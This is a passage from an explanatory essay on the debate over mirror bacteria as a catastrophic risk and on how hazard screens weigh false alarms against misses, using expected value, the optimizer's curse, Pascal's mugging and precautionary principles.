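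Both sides could be right, because Perrin is talking about patients and the 38 are worried about whole ecosystems. WHO accepts that new drugs and vaccines should be possible, but expects them to be very hard to make and distribute quickly, and thinks nobody could protect every affected species. An effective drug could greatly reduce deaths from infection, perhaps to well below a billion, without preventing harvests from failing.

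The five links are not independent, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If each had a 50% chance of holding, a figure invented for illustration, multiplying would give about a 3% chance that all five hold. But the last three links, the failure of immune systems, predators and antibiotics, would share one cause, the reversed molecules. If those three either all held or all failed, the chance would be 12.5%. The same reversal cuts the organism off from most of its food, so it also supports Ellington's case.

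### What would reassure the authors

Adamala and colleagues asked for "compelling evidence" that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers, and said they welcomed arguments they had not considered. They suggested studying how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, without making mirror bacteria or the key parts that would enable them. They did not specify a result that would be enough, so critics cannot easily tell what they would have to show.

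The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now offers grants for such experiments. If mirror molecules from many parts of a bacterium provoked a strong response in animals, the argument that mirror bacteria are dangerous would be much weaker. A weak response would remove the critics' best objection but leave open the questions about food and competition. Esvelt says nobody has yet seriously tried to refute the hypothesis. That is a little unfair to Perrin and Zhu, who have given specific reasons for doubt, although neither has shown that a mirror bacterium would be safe.

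### The response up to late 2026

More than a hundred scientists discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in the summer of 2025. Relman later told a Stanford audience that he and his colleagues had hoped for a fatal flaw in their logic but "could not find one", according to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* (2025) reports that scientists debated both risks and benefits at a conference in Manchester in September 2025.

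The National Academies held their workshop at the end of that month, at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The proceedings record individual speakers' views and no consensus. Several speakers saw clear benefits and few risks in mirror molecules. On mirror cells, one said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another wanted a research agenda to narrow the differences between experts' views.

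International bodies have taken firmer positions. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 WHO said that mirror life "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm". A month later, in *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board described the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", and asked for a global forum to set limits. These statements matter politically but add little independent evidence. WHO, for example, openly relies on the article in *Science*.

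Some funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for research that leads to a mirror microorganism. RAND has written scenarios in which political tension or the spread of biological tools leads someone towards mirror life, and has used them to test existing oversight. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many experts thought self-regulation might be enough until they heard the scenarios. Their reaction is a reason to examine the rules, but it doesn't show that the scenarios are likely, because a vivid story can change people's minds even if it is improbable.

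Work on detecting mirror bacteria has only begun. In November 2026, researchers at Strathclyde and Durham universities proposed adding fluorescent probes to a sample and measuring the twist of the light it gives off, which should reveal the handedness of its molecules. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that the researchers have not yet tested the method. They plan to start with ordinary cells, so they would not need a mirror organism to develop it.

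### Which earlier research to restrict

Hardly anyone wants to stop work on mirror drugs, and few people now defend building a whole mirror bacterium. The dispute is about research between those two, especially building a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make the proteins in every cell. A mirror ribosome might produce mirror drugs efficiently, but it would also be an essential part of a mirror cell.

Adamala would draw the line there. Zhu has been working towards a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and says his group is still years from success. He would draw the line later, when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. He thinks governments would still have time to act then, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make. Glass disagrees and says a mirror ribosome would shorten the estimate of 10 to 30 years. Oehm told BBC Science Focus that a line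 drawn just before the final bad outcome leaves no room for a small violation.

An advantage of Zhu's checkpoint is that everyone could see when somebody reached it. But it is safe only if he is right about how long the remaining work would take, and he has an interest in continuing his own research. Ellington has less reason to exaggerate the danger. He told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but even he suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

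### Mirror bacteria and the five conditions

| Condition for a serious candidate | How well mirror bacteria meet it |
|---|---|
| A definite cause | Firmly: a self-replicating bacterium with all its handed molecules reversed |
| A path to deaths on a global scale | Partly: the early steps are detailed, but nobody has shown how many people would die |
| Consistency with known science | Firmly: mirror molecules exist, and work with one another as expected |
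| No known limit that would stop it | Weakly: lack of food, competition or an immune response might, and nobody has measured them in a mirror organism |
| Survival of informed criticism | Fairly well: critics have found gaps but no refutation, and few experiments have tested the main claims |

Mirror bacteria are therefore a serious candidate, though the fourth condition is the most likely to fail. They also score well on Hansson's criteria for unknown dangers, but so did polywater. Chemical analysis has confirmed that mirror proteins and mirror DNA exist, which it never did for polywater. The doubt now is whether a whole organism made of them could live among its competitors. Feeding trials settled a similar doubt about altered *E. coli* in the 1970s, but nobody could safely run such a trial with a mirror bacterium.

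## How should a screen weigh false alarms against misses?

Mirror bacteria may be wrongly labeled a serious candidate, and even a correct label would not settle what anyone should do about them. A false alarm means treating a harmless candidate as dangerous, and a miss means dismissing or overlooking a dangerous one. With the same evidence, a screen that raises fewer false alarms will miss more dangers, so the people who run it have to choose how many of each to accept.

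Scientists usually try harder to avoid false alarms than misses, because a false claim that enters the body of knowledge distorts later research. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, several philosophers think regulators should do the opposite, since it can be disastrous to believe wrongly that a substance is safe. Critics object that anyone who always gives alarming evidence extra weight will end up with distorted beliefs. People can resolve much of this dispute by keeping their beliefs separate from their actions. Toxicologists, for example, often set a limit for people by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100, and they can do this without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive.

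### A different threshold for each action

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause harm H, and a precaution that costs C would prevent a share r of that harm. The expected loss is pH without the precaution and C + p(1 − r)H with it. The precaution is the better choice when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

p × rH > C

People should act if the probability (p) times the harm avoided (rH) exceeds the cost of the action (C). The threshold for p is therefore C ÷ (rH), so a costlier action requires a higher probability.

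A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is 1,000 expected deaths, so removing it is worth $1 billion to a government that will pay $1 million to save one life. A ban that worked perfectly but gave up $20 billion in benefits would be worth its cost only if the probability were above 1 in 50,000. A $5 million study might still be a bargain at one in a million. Someone can therefore consistently support studying a hazard and oppose banning it.

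### What a study is worth

A study is valuable only if it could change what people do. Economists call the expected gain from such a change the value of information.

In the example, a study that always gave the right answer would be worth almost $1 billion, because the government could ban the technology if it was dangerous and allow it otherwise. Suppose instead that the study would detect a real danger half the time and raise a false alarm about a harmless technology 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an alarm would increase the probability of danger from one in a million to about 1 in 20,000, which is high enough to justify a ban. The expected loss would fall from $1 billion to about $700 million, made up of $500 million from missed danger and $200 million from needless bans. The study would therefore be worth up to $300 million.

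With a false alarm rate of 5%, an alarm would raise the probability only to about 1 in 100,000. The government would not ban the technology even if the study raised an alarm, so the study would be worth nothing on its own. It could still be useful as a first stage for choosing which technologies get a better study.

Working in stages also saves money. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous and that a full assessment costs $1 million:

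| Method (invented figures) | Full assessments | Total cost | Dangers missed before full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess everything | 1,000 | $1 billion | 0 |
| First apply a $10,000 screen that passes 90% of dangers and 5% of harmless candidates | about 59 | $69 million | 1 |
| First apply a looser $10,000 screen that passes 99% of dangers and 30% of harmless candidates | about 307 | $317 million | 0.1 |

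The looser screen costs about $250 million more and finds roughly one more danger. If that danger could kill a billion people, the money is well spent even if the chance of that is small. A false alarm at this stage wastes only an assessment, so the first threshold should be low. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a similar idea in the economist Alan Randall's account of precaution, which would require less evidence of danger before people adopt a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence.

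### Why the most alarming estimate is usually too high

These calculations treat p as known, but for a new hazard it is an estimate with a large error. When analysts estimate many risks and pick the highest, they tend to pick one they have overestimated. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero.

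Suppose several options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that the highest of three estimates will be too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of 30 by about 2. The bias is smaller when the options really differ. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) changed to 0.54 to fix an error in their simulation.

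Rankings also favour whatever people understand least. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 30 charities that were equally good on average, but made the errors in the estimates four times as large for half of them. The charity with the highest estimate came from this poorly understood half 93% of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. A ranking of hazards would have the same bias. Mirror bacteria could rank above asteroids partly because estimates for mirror bacteria can be wrong by much more.

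Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement of what is likely before seeing the estimate. This example does so in powers of ten. The "true" probability here is the one an analyst would reach with unlimited time and money.

1. Suppose the true probabilities for hazards of this kind centre on 10^-7, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. About two-thirds of them then lie between 10^-8 and 10^-6.
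2. An analyst estimates 10^-4 for one hazard, and such estimates have an error of 1.5 powers of ten.
3. The weight on the estimate is 1² ÷ (1² + 1.5²), or about 0.31. The estimate is three powers of ten above the prior, so the centre moves up by 0.31 × 3, from −7 to about −6.1. The median is therefore near 8 × 10^-7.
4. The remaining standard deviation is √(1² × 1.5² ÷ (1² + 1.5²)), or about 0.83 powers of ten.
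5. For a distribution of this shape, the mean is the median times e^((0.83 × 2.3)² ÷ 2), where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. That makes it about six times the median, or near 5 × 10^-6.

The mean is so much higher because of the upper tail. There is only about a 10% chance that the true probability is above 10^-5, but those cases contribute nearly three-quarters of the mean.

For a hazard that could kill a billion people, the original estimate implied 100,000 expected deaths. The corrected mean implies about 5,000, so the original estimate overstated the risk about 20-fold. The median implies only about 800, but using it would understate the risk because expected deaths depend on the mean. The wide uncertainty is also a reason to study the hazard, which might show whether it is one of the dangerous 10%.

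The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were two powers of ten instead of one, the median would still fall, to about 8 × 10^-6, but the mean would be over 3 in 10,000, higher than the original estimate. titotal points out that analysts can't observe either the true spread or the spread of errors, and that estimates often share errors. The formula is therefore better as a warning than as a way to produce a final number.

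The correction also raises surprisingly low estimates. With the first prior, an estimate of 10^-13 would rise to a median of about 10^-9. This is another reason to doubt very low estimates such as Fouchier's.

### Pascal's mugging

One trouble with the rule of comparing expected harm with cost is that a large enough harm can justify action, however small its probability. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. The wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more days to make up for it.

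The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes an earlier version by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. That is closer to a warning of catastrophe, and a funder who worries about extinction may seem to be in Pascal's position. A common reply, which the article also gives, is that people already act on small chances of large effects when they vote, since one vote rarely decides an election. This is a fair defence of acting on a one in a million chance, but it doesn't explain what to do about a chance of one in 10 quadrillion.

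The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers a claim's probability in proportion to the number of people whose fate it places under one person's control. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* notes Yudkowsky's objection that people might then reject such a claim even when it was probable enough to deserve attention. The penalty would have been large for a physicist who correctly predicted in 1939 that a few leaders would soon be able to destroy whole cities.

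Another answer, from the reply about the dropped pencil, is that without real evidence Pascal has no reason to think paying the mugger is more likely to bring a vast reward than keeping his wallet.

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, asks whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. Russell's prior centres on 10^-16 with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and the error in Pascal's estimate has a standard deviation of three. He concludes that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, and so refuse an offer that seems to return 100 times its price but accept one that seems to return 1,000 times. The discount looks miscalculated, because on those assumptions the upper tail is wide enough to raise the mean to about 2.6 × 10^-12, which is higher than the estimate. This correction strengthens Russell's main conclusion that allowing for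 error changes which offers Pascal should accept, but some promise will always be large enough that he should accept it.

The problem is much less serious for a catastrophe that kills a billion people, because the number of deaths is limited. At the mugger's odds, a billion deaths amount to a ten-millionth of an expected death, which would be worth ten cents to prevent. The problem returns when people count future generations. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, without appealing to magic.

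### Ignoring very small probabilities

Ignoring every probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million, is an unreliable way to avoid the mugger because the result depends on how the risk is divided up. Suppose 1,000 laboratories together create a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year. Each laboratory's share is about 1 in 10 million, so a regulator who judged them separately would ignore them all. The same regulator could ignore the worldwide risk by considering one day at a time.

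Applying the cut-off to a whole activity over its whole life, as a defender might suggest, would require a rule for what counts as one activity. Nobody has a natural rule for this, and if people group enough small risks together, the total will pass any cut-off.

Screeners can't examine everything, so they still need a rule for when to stop. They can derive a limit from the cost of looking. If a first look costs $10,000 and a life is valued at $1 million, it isn't worth the money when the chance of a billion deaths is below 1 in 100 billion. That limit falls if looking becomes cheaper, and it is far lower than the cut-offs that would exclude the laboratories.

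### Precautionary principles

Other critics think expected value gives catastrophe too little weight. Hansson notes that a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths has the same expected value as a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths, though there can be moral reasons to consider one worse. He also says engineers should consider installing sprinklers even when the estimated risk of fire is too low to justify the expense, because the estimate may have left out a possible cause of fire.

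Precautionary principles are attempts to turn this caution into a rule. The 1992 Rio Declaration has a mild version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger 1998 Wingspread Statement calls for precautions even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

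The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strongest versions of the precautionary principle as "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both carry risks and those versions forbid both (*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003). He does favour special precautions against catastrophe, and gives three reasons in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006): people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and probabilities may be unknown. The first two are reasons to apply the expected value rule properly, and only the third is a reason to go beyond it.

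One way to go beyond it is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can lead to absurdly cautious choices. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first, even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases where probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, people care little about gains above the safe minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

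Even cautious rules can conflict. In an example from Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and iron acetate might save it, prove unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without, so maximin, which compares worst outcomes, favours doing nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative. Treatment could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than treatment, so this rule favours treatment.

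The philosopher Neil Manson raised a more general objection, that a precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a ban, the same principle also forbids the ban, because the ban could conceivably wreck the economy and lead to nuclear war. Some versions of the precautionary principle require more than a bare possibility. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* quotes one that applies when "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" for the catastrophe.

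Daniel Steel's version deals with the objection more directly. Precautionary rules have three adjustable parts: how bad the threat must be, how much evidence is needed, and what precaution follows. Steel requires that the rule not also count against the precaution it recommends, and that people choose the least costly precaution that passes this test. To set the standard of evidence, they first choose a safety target and then use the least demanding standard that keeps the rule from contradicting itself.

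Requiring a modest standard of evidence is a good answer to Manson's imaginary war, because it excludes the war but keeps a danger such as mirror bacteria. It helps less when both acting and not acting could cause catastrophe through a credible mechanism, as with plans to cool the planet. People then have to compare the probabilities, however rough.

### What each mistake costs

The most obvious harm from a false alarm is the loss of a benefit, such as a medicine that nobody develops. A false alarm can also stop the research that would show it was false, as Hansson feared with polywater.

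False alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning. The evidence comes mostly from storms and is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little effect on people's decisions about whether to evacuate. Storm warnings are frequent and soon prove right or wrong, so these results are a weak guide to how governments react to warnings of global catastrophe. Scientists can limit the damage to their credibility by asking only for a study when the evidence doesn't support anything more.

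Publicizing a hazard can also be dangerous, because a warning may give someone who wants to cause harm an idea, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The danger depends on how much the warning would help that person. A general description of mirror bacteria gives a terrorist little help, since building them would take years of advanced research, whereas instructions for making an existing virus deadlier could be useful at once. Secrecy is also risky because it can prevent outside review, as it did for the physicists at Trinity. The biologists who studied mirror bacteria took a middle course by consulting specialists privately before publishing.

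But some harm cannot be undone. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), also by Sunstein, compares precaution against such harm to buying an option, in which people give up something now to be able to prevent the harm later. A one-year pause on a technology sacrifices a year of its benefits, while an organism that spreads may be impossible to recall once released. Delay can also cause permanent losses, however, such as the deaths of patients who needed the medicine. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Calling a loss irreversible therefore cannot settle a dispute without some account of how much each side would lose.

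### Who should have to prove what

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that proposals to reverse the burden of proof usually require developers to show that a technology meets a set standard of safety before they go ahead, instead of requiring opponents to show harm before anyone can stop them. People often mistake this for a demand to prove absolute safety, which nobody could do. Reversing the burden also affects how much people find out, because it gives companies a reason to run tests that they would have a reason to avoid if they could sell a product until somebody proved harm.

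The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden of proof, so that opponents must provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and developers must provide information about their activity. Johnson warns in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* that if courts put the whole burden on opponents and never stopped an experiment over an uncertain risk, the law would fail when people most needed it. Basic research might wither, however, if courts put the whole burden on developers and refused to allow any uncertain risk.

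Sharing the burden of proof suits screening in stages. The person who raises the alarm should first describe a mechanism that others can check, because otherwise people could block any work without good reason. The burden should then shift to those who want to go ahead, and increase with how large and how irreversible the harm could be. Biologists have described a mechanism for mirror bacteria, so anyone who wants to build them should have to show that lack of nutrients, competition or immune systems would stop them. Chemists who make single mirror molecules for medicines should have much less to prove, since those molecules can't reproduce.
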